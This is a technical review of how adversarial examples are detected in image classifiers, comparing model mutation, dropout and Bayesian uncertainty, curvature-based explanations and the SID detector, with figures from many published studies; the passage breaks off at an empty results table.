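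| Mutation | MNIST: attacks caught | MNIST: natural inputs cleared | MNIST: mutants | CIFAR-10: attacks caught | CIFAR-10: natural inputs cleared | CIFAR-10: mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron inversion | 96.4% | 89.7% | 74 | 90.6% | 74.0% | 86 |
| Gaussian fuzzing | 94.9% | 90.8% | 76 | 85.5% | 79.3% | 122 |
| Weight shuffling | 91.4% | 92.9% | 105 | 74.8% | 81.6% | 176 |
| Neuron switching | 83.9% | 94.7% | 145 | 56.6% | 84.6% | 303 |

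On both datasets, the more attacks a mutation catches, the fewer natural inputs it correctly accepts. Neuron inversion catches the most attacks partly because it flags more inputs overall, including natural ones. Wang and colleagues report no detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 for examples made with a substitute network, because their substitute was less than 50% accurate. These examples had the lowest label change rates on that dataset.

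Neuron inversion wrongly flags 26% of correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, although the error bounds are 5%. The bounds limit only errors in deciding whether an input's label change rate is above the threshold. Many natural inputs really are above it, because the threshold is just above their average rate and individual images vary widely. Raising the threshold flags fewer natural inputs but misses more attacks and requires more mutants.

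The group's earlier detector, which alters the image instead of the network, used the same sequential test but with a different balance between accepting natural images and catching adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that it accepted about 98% of natural images as natural but caught only about 56% of Carlini–Wagner examples and 75% of JSMA examples. The higher detection rates in the mutation study may come as much from this choice of balance as from altering networks instead of images.

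The time the test takes depends on whether the mutants already exist. Producing one acceptable GoogLeNet mutant by neuron inversion took 16.1 seconds, so 500 would take over two hours, but a defender can store and reuse them. A forward pass through a mutant took about 0.3 milliseconds, so 86 mutants take 26 milliseconds and 233 take 70, consistent with the reported limit of 0.1 seconds per input. The larger number matters more in practice because most inputs to a working system are natural, and the test needs at least 233 mutants to clear a natural input. For a large model, such a test would multiply the computation for each natural input by more than two hundred.

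### A retest with fewer mutants

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *GGT*, retested model mutation on other networks, with at most 100 mutants per input. It detected 74.7% of adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet18 network and 44.8% on SVHN with VGG16. Among inputs that the original network labelled with more than 90% confidence, the rates were 58.7% and 32.6%. Chen and colleagues were presenting a rival detector, so they had little reason to tune the mutation method.

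The signal separated adversarial from normal inputs better than these detection rates suggest. With neuron inversion on SVHN, the AUC was 0.88 for FGSM, 0.89 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.97 for DeepFool. The test used an average of 77 mutants there, out of a limit of 100, so many inputs probably reached the limit without a decision. Results also depended heavily on the type of mutation. Gaussian fuzzing, which had nearly matched neuron inversion in the original study, had an AUC of only 0.67 for Carlini–Wagner examples on SVHN.

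Chen and colleagues argue that mutants are so similar to the original network that their boundaries rarely differ enough to expose an adversarial example far from the original boundary. Their detector uses pruned networks instead. They divide each layer's channels into 64 groups, use a random graph to keep each group's connections to only three others, and retrain the network. Pruning removes about 95% of the connections, but accuracy after retraining stays above 85% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN. The detector then computes the label change rate as before.

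The pruned networks detected 93.6% of adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, using about 30 networks per input. The AUC for Carlini–Wagner examples was 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on SVHN. Each pruned network needs about 5% of the original's computation, so running 30 of them takes about as much as one and a half passes through the original. Training them beforehand takes more computation, which is why Wang and colleagues had ruled out mutations that require training.

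### Dropout as a source of random networks

Engineers normally use dropout only in training, to stop a network from relying too heavily on a few neurons. If it stays on afterwards, each pass switches off different neurons and so uses a different random network. These random networks don't need to be screened for accuracy, because the original network was trained to work with neurons missing.

Feinman and colleagues ran each image through the network 50 times, randomly switching off half the neurons in certain layers each time. Their uncertainty score adds up the variance of each class's probability across the passes. If a two-class network gives (1, 0) on half the passes and (0, 1) on the other half, each probability has a variance of 0.25 and the score is 0.5. If it gives (0.7, 0.3) every time, the score is 0, even though the network is uncertain. The score therefore measures disagreement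 between the random networks, as the label change rate does, but it also includes changes in probability that don't change the label.

One of their experiments tests directly how the signal depends on where the attack stops. Feinman and colleagues ran BIM in two versions. One stopped as soon as the label changed, and the other continued for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. They then counted how often the uncertainty was higher for the adversarial image than for its original:

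| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BIM, stopped at the first wrong label | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM, continued well past it | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% |

Both versions of BIM attack the same network with the same kind of step. On CIFAR-10, the longer attack moved the image 2.14 units in L2, compared with 0.48 for the shorter one, and the signal reversed. In 96% of cases, the randomly changed networks disagreed no more about the adversarial image than about the original.

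Feinman and colleagues' combined detector obscures this failure because it adds a density estimate, which measures how close an input's internal representation lies to those of training images with the same label. On the longer BIM attack, density fell for 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images, and the combined AUC was 0.95. The density estimate must have provided nearly all of that detection ability, because the dropout measure changed in the wrong direction.

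Dropout can be effective at detecting adversarial examples when the attack stops near the decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that the dropout detector caught 75% of ordinary Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

### Bayesian networks and a failed replication

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The distribution reflects which weights fit the training data, and each draw from it gives a complete network. Dropout approximates a Bayesian neural network with little computation.

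Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, examined why mutual information seemed to detect adversarial examples well. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If half the draws give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of one bit. Each separate prediction has zero entropy, so the mutual information is one bit. If every draw gives (0.5, 0.5), the mutual information is zero, so an ambiguous image on which all the draws agree is not flagged.

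In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found several errors in Smith and Gal's code. The code leaked information between images in the same batch at test time, cropped the noisy comparison images incorrectly, and applied the softmax twice, which weakened the attack. After they corrected these errors, the detector did no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over plain entropy.

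Feng and colleagues then tested four ways of building Bayesian networks. They mixed clean and adversarial images in equal numbers, rejected the most uncertain images first, and measured the network's accuracy on the rest, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If every clean image gets the right label and every adversarial one the wrong label, random rejection scores 50%. A perfect detector scores 87.5%, and one that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5%. Some of the results were:

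| Network | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, near-exact Bayesian sampling | 86.7% | 63.2% |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10, newer approximation (function-space variational inference) | 85.2% | 20.8% |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works like BIM but usually starts from a random point near the original image. Under PGD, most of these detectors did much worse than random rejection, because they rejected clean images before adversarial ones. Near-exact sampling on MNIST still did better than random rejection, but it is practical only for networks with at most a few hundred thousand weights. The FGSM scores look better partly because that attack often fails. For example, the CIFAR-10 dropout network still labelled 26% of FGSM images correctly.

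At each step in this test, PGD attacked the average prediction of ten random draws. This steered it toward images that most draws would mislabel in the same way, even though lowering the uncertainty was not its objective. Feinman and colleagues' longer BIM attack had a similar result simply because it kept taking steps. Wang and colleagues did not test this case, because none of their attacks both takes many steps and continues past the boundary.

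### The 2025 comparison

Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, filled part of that gap. They tested the label change rate against PGD and four other attacks, on the same two architectures as Wang and colleagues. Their own detector adds random noise to the image, records how much the outputs of selected neurons change, and passes the result to a small classifier. A third detector attacks the input again and measures how hard it is to change its label. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) describe a method of this kind in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*. It counts the attack steps, since an adversarial example near the boundary should need fewer of them than a natural input. The AUCs on CIFAR-10 were:

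| Attack | Label change rate | Pu and colleagues' detector | Attacking the input again |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.862 | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| PGD | 0.874 | 0.989 | 0.901 |
| JSMA | 0.968 | 0.910 | 0.989 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.906 | 0.996 | 0.918 |
| DeepFool | 0.961 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

The label change rate came close to its original results. For the four attacks that both studies used on CIFAR-10, its AUCs were 0.5 to 3.4 points below those Wang and colleagues reported for neuron inversion. It also ranked PGD examples well above natural inputs, unlike the Bayesian detectors. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Pu and colleagues used an attack toolkit's default settings, while Feng and colleagues attacked the average of many random networks.

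The label change rate still performed worse than both alternatives on most attacks. Pu and colleagues' detector outperformed it on every attack except JSMA, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. That detector was trained on FGSM, PGD and JSMA examples, whereas the label change rate needs no adversarial examples. But the detector also did better on Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which were not in its training set. Pu and colleagues suggest that their noise, which is spread over the whole image, is poorly suited to JSMA, which alters only a few pixels.

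Attacking the input again beat the label change rate in all ten comparisons. The repeated attack searches for the shortest way across the boundary, while mutants move the boundary in random directions and may miss the place where an input is vulnerable. If the aim is only to find inputs close to the boundary, a directed search seems better. Pu and colleagues also tested their own detector on ImageNet, where it reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99, but they did not test the label change rate there. These results therefore don't show how well the label change rate works on large photographs with a thousand classes.

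### Speech, text and transformers

Researchers have also used random changes to the network to detect adversarial audio and text. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (2020) used dropout to detect recordings altered to make a speech recogniser mistranscribe them. For text classifiers, *ADDMU* (2022) combined model and data uncertainty to detect adversarial examples that lie far from the decision boundary.

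Several recent detectors leave the network unchanged. In their tests on speaker recognition, Pu and colleagues add noise to the recording. *Protego* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is designed for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how much weight to give each one. It looks for unusual patterns in those weights, with reported AUCs above 0.95 on six attacks. In *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) slide a mask across the image and measure how much the network's confidence varies.

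For language models, the closest counterpart is SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety rules. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) explains that SmoothLLM randomly changes the prompt and combines the model's responses, because jailbreak prompts tend to be unstable near a decision boundary. Unlike mutation and dropout, this test doesn't require access to the model's weights, so a company that only rents a model can use it.

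## Closeness to the boundary and curvature as explanations

Researchers have offered two explanations for why adversarial examples change label so often when the network changes. The first is that they lie very close to the decision boundary, so almost any movement of the boundary can return them to their original class. The second is that they lie where the boundary curves sharply, so a change to the curved parts changes their labels but not those of natural inputs. The first explanation suggests that a detector can change the network at random, while under the second the change must be designed to alter the curved parts.

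### The two arguments

The argument from closeness comes from Wang and colleagues:

1. Attacks look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so most adversarial examples end up just past the boundary.
2. Most natural inputs lie further from it.
3. A random change to the network moves the boundary slightly, which puts many adversarial examples back on the correct side but moves few natural inputs across.

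Wang and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial examples lie close to the decision boundary and illustrate this with a drawing. They measured label changes but did not measure distances to the boundary. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, also states that most adversarial examples lie close to the boundary "by construction". This is true of DeepFool but less true of attacks that use up a fixed perturbation budget.

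The argument from curvature comes from *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, the SID paper:

1. The shortest way across the boundary usually leads to a highly curved part of it.
2. Many images share the same vulnerable directions, so adversarial examples gather near a few curved regions.
3. If a second classifier has a different boundary in those regions and a similar one elsewhere, the two classifiers will disagree about adversarial examples and agree about natural inputs.

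The first two steps rest on earlier work by Alhussein Fawzi and co-authors. The paper's own evidence in its main text consists of score differences and detection results, with no curvature measurements.

Closeness can explain a flip without curvature, as in the cat-and-dog example, where the boundary is a straight line and a small shift still flips the DeepFool point. The two explanations make different predictions. If closeness is the whole explanation, a natural input should flip as often as an adversarial example at the same distance from the boundary. If curvature matters, natural inputs beside a flat stretch of the boundary should keep their labels under a change aimed at the curved parts. A direct test would compare natural and adversarial inputs at equal distances, which neither paper does in its main experiments.

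### How close natural inputs are

Natural inputs are also close to a boundary in the worst direction. When Paiton and colleagues moved their 100 CIFAR-10 images in that direction, an ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 95.25% to 51.43% at an L2 distance of 0.1, and to 1.91% at 0.25. Relative to the starting accuracy, 46 of the 100 images had a boundary within 0.1 and 98 had one within 0.25. A distance of 0.1 is about a seventeenth of the largest L2 change that the usual limit of 8/255 per colour value allows.

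This doesn't refute the closeness explanation, which requires only that adversarial examples be much closer to the boundary than natural inputs are. If the boundary is 0.1 away from an image, DeepFool's 2% overshoot puts the adversarial example 0.002 past it, fifty times closer than the original image.

A rough calculation suggests that this difference could be enough. Suppose each mutant moves the boundary towards or away from an image by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.06. A natural image at distance 0.1 would then change label about 5% of the time, and the DeepFool example about 49% of the time. Wang and colleagues measured 5.1% and 47.7% on CIFAR-10 at their middle mutation rate. The value 0.06 was chosen to fit the 5.1% rate, and the two studies used different networks, so the match shows only that closeness could explain the DeepFool result without curvature.

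Closeness to the boundary explains the results for the Carlini–Wagner attack less well. At its lowest confidence setting, this attack also stops next to the boundary, so its examples should change label about as often as DeepFool's. On MNIST, however, they changed label much less often. A higher confidence setting could explain the gap. If the setting was not higher, these examples must respond less to changes in the weights than DeepFool examples at a similar distance.

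Some attacks don't stop near the boundary at all. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, found that gradient-based attacks tend to carry images into large regions where the network is confidently wrong and its loss barely responds to small weight changes. They derived a formula for this response in the network's last layer of weights:

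relative sharpness = ‖w‖² × Σ p_j(1 − p_j) × ‖φ‖²

Here w is the layer's weights, φ is its list of input values, and p_j is the probability of class j. With two classes, the middle term is 0.5 when the classes tie and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 99%. If the other terms stay the same, a confident mistake is about 25 times less sharp than a tie. The closeness argument fails at its first step for confident mistakes.

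### What curvature measures

Walter and colleagues use "flat" to describe how the loss responds to changes in the weights, whereas the curvature explanation concerns the shape of the decision boundary in image space. In *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, Sun (2026) notes that most work on curvature uses the loss or the scores because their second derivatives are easier to compute than the boundary's curvature.

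To define boundary curvature, let F be the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, so that F = 0 on the boundary. For a direction v along the boundary, the curvature is

κ(v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. The size of κ is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary in that direction. A flat boundary has a curvature of 0, and a circle of radius 10 has a curvature of 0.1.

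The sign says which way the boundary bends:

- If κ is positive, the boundary wraps round the natural input, as a bowl wraps round a marble inside it.
- If κ is negative, the wrong class's region bulges towards the natural input, like a ball beside it.

The decision boundary for CIFAR-10 images has 3,071 independent directions at each point, and it can curve toward one side in some directions and toward the other in others. The principal curvatures are its curvatures along a set of 3,071 perpendicular directions that includes those where it bends most and least. The mean curvature is their average.

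Curvature is difficult to measure. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) point out in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that common image networks have boundaries made of flat pieces, so the exact curvature is zero or undefined everywhere. Published curvature values for such networks describe a smooth approximation. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks with smooth units.

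Paiton and colleagues also tested earlier formulas on spheres, where the curvature is known. For a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, every principal curvature is 0.1, but one formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's work was off by about 150,000 on average. They accept that the earlier measurements may still be correct for the networks in those studies.

### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the principal curvatures of two networks' decision boundaries at the point nearest each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, and the negative ones were stronger overall.

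They then checked whether different images share the curved directions. From 100 training images they extracted the 200 directions in which the boundary tended to curve most, and these also curved the boundary near images that they had not used. The next table shows how much of various changes lies within those 200 directions, as a share of the change's length:

| Type of change | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
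| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial change (DeepFool) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two natural images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The random figure is what we would expect by chance, since √(200/3,072) is about 0.25. Lengths combine by their squares, so on LeNet the 200 directions contain 41% of the adversarial change's squared length, against 6.5% for random noise. This supports the claim that images share vulnerable directions and that these overlap with the directions in which the boundary curves. However, 59% of the adversarial change's squared length lies outside the 200 directions.

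The table gives weaker support to the claim that attacks lead to places where the boundary is unusually curved. The shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle, while the curved directions at that point run along the boundary. The overlap therefore compares an attack on one image with directions in which the boundary curves near many other images. It doesn't show whether the boundary is more curved where the attack crosses it than elsewhere.

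### Detecting a perturbed image from the sign

Fawzi and colleagues also built a detector from curvature. It draws random directions, estimates the mean curvature from the second derivatives of the scores, and averages this estimate over the boundaries with all other classes. The detector treats the predicted label as correct, accepts the input if the average is below a threshold, and flags it otherwise. It needs no adversarial examples for training.

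On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the sign alone identified 97% and 94% of natural images and 96% and 93% of DeepFool examples. With the best threshold, the detector's accuracy on ImageNet exceeded 95% for GoogLeNet. Choosing the class with the largest positive curvature recovered the original label for 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

The text describes the curvature near natural images as negative, but the table of results lists it as positive for 97% and 94% of these images. These signs are consistent if the table subtracts the scores in the opposite order. The detection algorithm subtracts the predicted class's score from the other classes' scores and classifies inputs with negative curvature as natural, so the wrong class's region must bulge towards natural images.

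The detector works because the natural image and its DeepFool version lie on opposite sides of the same part of the decision boundary. The boundary bulges toward the natural image and curves around the adversarial one, so the sign of its curvature depends on which image it is measured from. The magnitude is about the same for both, because they have nearly the same nearest boundary point. Fawzi and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that adversarial examples lie near more sharply curved parts of the boundary than their originals do.

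The method also assumes that the input is close to the boundary, because it computes curvature at the input itself. Detection got worse when Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the adversarial changes by 2 and by 5, and they attribute this to the method's reliance on local geometry.

### What flattening does in two dimensions

The SID paper illustrates its argument with a drawing in which the second classifier flattens a curved part of the boundary. Whether this restores an adversarial example's true label depends on which way the boundary bends.

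Put a natural image at height 0, with the nearest boundary point directly above it at height 1. The wrong class lies above the boundary. Let v be the horizontal position, and consider two boundaries between v = −2 and v = 2:

- Bulging towards the image: height = 1 + 0.1v²
- Wrapping round the image: height = 1 − 0.1v²

Now flatten each curve by replacing it with the straight line between its ends. The bulge retreats to a height of 1.4, while the wrapping boundary drops to 0.6. For inputs at v = 0, the labels are:

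| Input | Height | Before flattening | After flattening the bulge | After flattening the wrapping boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, far from the boundary | 0 | correct | correct | correct |
| Natural, near the boundary | 0.8 | correct | correct | wrong |
| Adversarial, just past it | 1.02 | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Adversarial, well past it | 1.5 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Flattening a bulge in the boundary restores the correct label of the adversarial example just past it without changing the label of either natural input, as the curvature explanation requires. But if the boundary wraps around the image, flattening it leaves the adversarial example misclassified and causes a natural input to be misclassified too.

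Flattening a section of the boundary moves it by κa²/2, where κ is the curvature and a is half the section's width. With |κ| = 0.2 and a = 2, the boundary moves by 0.4. An adversarial example more than 0.4 past the boundary keeps its wrong label, so the curvature explanation also requires the example to be close to the boundary. Curvature adds a reason for the boundary to move in the direction that can correct the label.

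The result also depends on how the second classifier flattens the curve. If it replaces the curve with the tangent line at the nearest point, the boundary stays at height 1 there, and neither adversarial example regains its true label.

### Which way real boundaries bend

For 50 CIFAR-10 images, Paiton and colleagues found that the decision boundary's mean curvature was stronger at points between a test image and an adversarial version of it than at points between two test images. This is more direct evidence for the first step of the curvature argument than Fawzi and colleagues' measurements, because it compares different parts of the boundary.

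Every point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. In the ordinarily trained network, the mean near natural images tended to be negative. Negative curvature means that the middle of the boundary bulges towards the image and the sides bend away, although Paiton and colleagues' description of it as "bowing outward" could suggest the opposite. The sign can be worked out from their remark that the boundary point nearest to an image can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the image. That condition makes sense only if positive curvature means wrapping round the image, because a boundary that wrapped round more tightly would have other points closer to the image.

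On average, then, real boundaries curve in the direction that lets flattening restore the true label. Fawzi (2018), the published version of the earlier study, reports the same tendency toward negative curvature across different images, networks and datasets. It also shows that class regions are not convex. A random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of more images kept it much less often.

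However, the bulges are not narrow spikes. Even in the tenth perpendicular direction that Paiton and colleagues found, a change of 0.25 altered the label of 89 of the 100 images. Because the boundary stays close in so many directions, they reject the hypothesis that narrow spikes cause adversarial examples.

Under the curvature explanation, a broad bulge has the advantage that flattening it moves the boundary further. But it also makes it harder to change only a small part of the boundary and keep the rest. Natural images of the other class may lie inside the bulge, and flattening it could cause them to be misclassified.

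Jetley and colleagues give another reason to expect such losses. They moved images along different directions and recorded the class scores. Adding or subtracting a strongly curved direction changed a network's answer from bird to frog, while moving along a flat one left a truck's score largely unchanged. They found that networks classify ordinary images mainly by the same directions that make the networks vulnerable to attack. Suppressing a network's response to those directions therefore lowers its accuracy, unless its design or training also changes. A second classifier whose boundary is very different along those directions may also disagree with the first about natural images.

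### How stable labels are under noise

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, measured label stability without measuring the distance to the boundary, by adding Gaussian noise to an image and counting how often its label stayed the same. An image's 0.7-persistence is the largest noise level up to which at least 70% of the noisy copies keep its label. A higher value means a more stable label, whether or not that label is correct.

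These are averages for some of their networks. The MNIST rows use 300 natural and 300 adversarial images, and the ImageNet rows use photographs of goldfinches and adversarial images made from them.

| Network | Natural | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer, strongest regularisation | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 64 channels | 0.81 | 0.087 |
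| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

Adversarial examples are not inherently unstable. On VGG16, natural labels survived about thirteen times as much noise as adversarial ones, but on the simplest MNIST network, adversarial labels were more than six times as stable as natural ones. Bell and colleagues explain that an attack on the MNIST network must change an image so much that the result is more stable than a natural image.

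Bell and colleagues also measured persistence along a straight line from a goldfinch image to an adversarial version of it on VGG16. Persistence dropped sharply where the label changed. If the boundary were flat, points at equal distances on either side would be equally stable, so they infer that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class. Fawzi and colleagues' algorithm and Paiton and colleagues' measurements imply the same direction of curvature.

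Even slight curvature can have this effect in many dimensions. If noise has standard deviation σ in each of n − 1 directions along the boundary, and the mean curvature is κ̄, the boundary's average displacement relative to the noisy copies is

½(n − 1)κ̄σ²

For example, for a CIFAR-10 image with a mean curvature of −0.01 and noise of 0.05, the boundary recedes by about 0.038 on average. Ignoring variation around that average, a natural image 0.002 from the boundary keeps its label 79% of the time, while an adversarial example 0.002 past it keeps its label only 23% of the time. Both figures would be 52% with a flat boundary, so the difference in stability is due to curvature.

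But Bell and colleagues added noise to images rather than to networks. Image noise moves an input in thousands of directions at once, so small curvatures add up. A mutant moves the boundary instead, and the change doesn't necessarily favour the natural class. Their results therefore support curvature as an explanation for sensitivity to image noise more than for sensitivity to mutants.

Bell and colleagues also suggest that the angle of the boundary matters. They found that lines between two test images tend to cross the boundary at a slant, while lines to adversarial examples cross it closer to a right angle. An image can therefore be near the boundary even if the boundary is far away along a line to another natural image.

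### Adversarial examples without much curvature

Daniely and Mehalel's proof for convolutional networks with random weights shows that adversarial examples can exist where the classifier is almost linear. The argument has three parts, each true with high probability:

1. The network's output for the input is at most some constant a in size. Its sign gives the label.
2. The gradient of the output has length at least C.
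3. Within a distance of 2a/C from the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 throughout that neighbourhood. Moving along the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the label flips.

The third part limits how much the boundary can bend. Wherever the boundary passes through that neighbourhood, its perpendicular is within about 20 degrees of the gradient at the input. Adversarial examples therefore do not require high curvature, at least in these networks. Because these networks are untrained, the result is compatible with the stronger curvature that Paiton and colleagues found after training.

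### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training could help separate the two explanations because it changes both distance and curvature. In Paiton and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 90.83% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was still 79.93% at an L2 distance of 0.25 and 65.4% at 0.5, where the ordinary network's accuracy was zero. Adversarial training also raised the distance at which half of the images had met a boundary from just over 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1.

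The boundary also became flatter, both near adversarial examples and between test images. The difference was clearest in the directions where the boundary was closest, and smaller in random directions. Training method affected distance and curvature much more than network architecture or test accuracy did.

If closeness to the boundary explains the signal, an attack that stops just past the boundary should remain easy to detect on an adversarially trained network. The contrast with natural images may even grow, because they are now further from the boundary. If curvature explains the signal, a second classifier designed to change the curved parts should lose much of its advantage, because there is less curvature to remove. The main experiments of Wang and colleagues and of the SID paper don't include adversarially trained networks, so they test neither prediction.

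## The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector and its second classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, Jinyu Tian, Jiantao Zhou, Yuanman Li and Jia Duan based the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) on the curvature explanation. Its dual classifier should differ from the primal classifier mainly where the primal classifier's decision boundary curves sharply.

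### The problem SID tries to solve

Let f be the primal classifier and g the dual one. In outline, SID looks for the g that solves this problem:

minimise the average of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ over natural inputs x

subject to ‖f(x′) − g(x′)‖ ≥ ξ for adversarial inputs x′

Here ξ is a positive number fixed in advance. The two classifiers should give natural inputs almost the same scores, and their scores on any adversarial input should differ by at least ξ. Anyone who had such a g could detect attacks by flagging every input on which the two classifiers' scores differ by ξ or more. Solving the problem exactly is therefore as hard as detecting adversarial examples.

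Training g directly on the two conditions with a collected set of adversarial examples overfits. A network with millions of weights can learn to respond to the particular attacked images in its training set without necessarily responding the same way to new ones.

The classifier g could also satisfy the constraint on the training attacks without moving the decision boundary, by copying f but adding the same large number to all ten scores whenever an image resembled one of those attacks.

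SID puts a simple linear transform in front of the second network and trains that network as an ordinary classifier, rather than solving the problem directly. The transform reduces the number of dimensions, so many different images produce the same output, and the second network cannot respond to some of the changes that fooled the first. The paper also gives theorems that link such a transform to the shape of the dual classifier's boundary. Because the transform has only four adjustable numbers, it has almost no capacity to memorise individual attacks.

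### The weighted average wavelet transform

One level of a wavelet transform splits an image into four sub-bands, each half as wide and half as high as the original. The first contains local averages, and the other three contain differences between top and bottom, left and right, and along the diagonals. SID multiplies each sub-band by a trained weight and adds the results, which reduces a colour image from CIFAR-10 from 3,072 numbers to 768.

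The Haar wavelet, the simplest kind, shows what this does to the pixels. Take a block of four pixels with a and b on top and c and d below:

- smooth = (a + b + c + d)/2
- top–bottom = (a + b − c − d)/2
- left–right = (a − b + c − d)/2
- diagonal = (a − b − c + d)/2

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the pixels are 100, 102, 98 and 100. The sub-band values are 200, 2, −2 and 0, so the output is 100. If an attacker changes the pixels by +8, −8, −8 and +8, only the diagonal value changes, from 0 to 16, and the output rises to 101.6. Making all four pixels brighter by 8 would have raised it to 108. With these weights, the second network receives the full change in overall brightness but only a fifth of the checkerboard pattern.

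The four Haar sub-bands are independent combinations of the four pixels, so the right weights can produce any weighted sum of those pixels. In the Haar case, SID's transform is therefore the same as a single learned 2-by-2 filter that moves across the image in steps of two, and the second network doesn't depend on anything specific to wavelets.

This suggests an explanation of SID that does not involve curvature. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so a transform that favours the smooth sub-band keeps most of a photograph's content. If an attack relies on fine patterns that the transform weakens, the two classifiers will give different scores. Feature squeezing also exploits this reliance on fine patterns.

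### Training the detector

With both classifiers trained, SID computes the difference vector S(x) for each input and passes it to a small network with two fully connected layers. That network learns to sort inputs into three groups:

1. adversarial inputs
2. natural inputs to which the two classifiers give the same label
3. natural inputs to which they give different labels

The third group exists because two good classifiers still disagree fairly often. If one is right on 92% of natural images and the other on 90%, they disagree on at least 2% of them, and on as many as 18% if they never fail on the same image. A detector that flagged every disagreement could have a false positive rate of 18%. Because these images have their own group, the detector can learn how an ordinary disagreement differs from one caused by an attack. The training data also include copies of natural images with random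 noise, so that the detector doesn't learn to flag every disturbed image. At test time, SID merges the two natural groups and classifies each image as adversarial or natural.

Because the detector needs labelled adversarial examples, a defender has to guess which attacks to train on.

### The original results

The authors tested SID on two networks, ResNet34 and VGG19, with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Besides feature squeezing, they compared it with two detectors that read the network's internal activations:

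- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data around an input seem to fill. On a flat sheet, doubling the search radius finds about four times as many neighbours, and in a solid it finds about eight times as many. Adversarial examples tend to lie where the estimate is high.
- The Mahalanobis detector fits a normal distribution to the activations of each class and measures how far an input lies from the nearest class, relative to that class's spread.

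SID detected DeepFool examples with an AUC of 0.971 on ResNet34 with CIFAR-10. For FGSM examples on VGG19 with the same dataset, its AUC was only 0.849, while the Mahalanobis detector reached 0.998. These results fit how the attacks work. FGSM's larger changes are easier to detect in the internal activations than DeepFool's, and a second classifier is more likely to make the same mistake as the first on an image well past the decision boundary.

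The SID paper also trained the detector on one attack and tested it on others. It concludes that SID generalizes to unfamiliar attacks better than its three rivals, with the greatest advantage when the perturbations are small. The table for this experiment also includes cases where the training and test attacks are the same. Those scores should match the main results but do not, and the 0.971 reported there is 0.960 here. A separate training run or a different split of the images could easily cause this gap. Whatever the cause, a one-point lead over a rival in these tables means little.

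High detection scores also don't confirm the geometric argument behind SID. The detector learns from labelled attacks, so it will use any regular difference between the difference vectors of clean and adversarial inputs, whatever causes it. For example, an attack that makes the wrong class's raw score extreme will produce a large entry in f(x) − g(x) even if g's boundary is no different in the curved regions. Training the same small detector on f(x) alone would show how much the second classifier contributes.

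### Later tests of SID

*Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples* introduced the rival Prediction Inconsistency Detector (PID) and retested SID with its released code. The tests used VGG19 on CIFAR-10, trained once normally and once adversarially. The results below come from the conditions most favorable to SID, because each detector was trained on the same attack it was tested on.

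| Attack | SID, ordinary network | Feature squeezing, ordinary network | SID, adversarially trained network |
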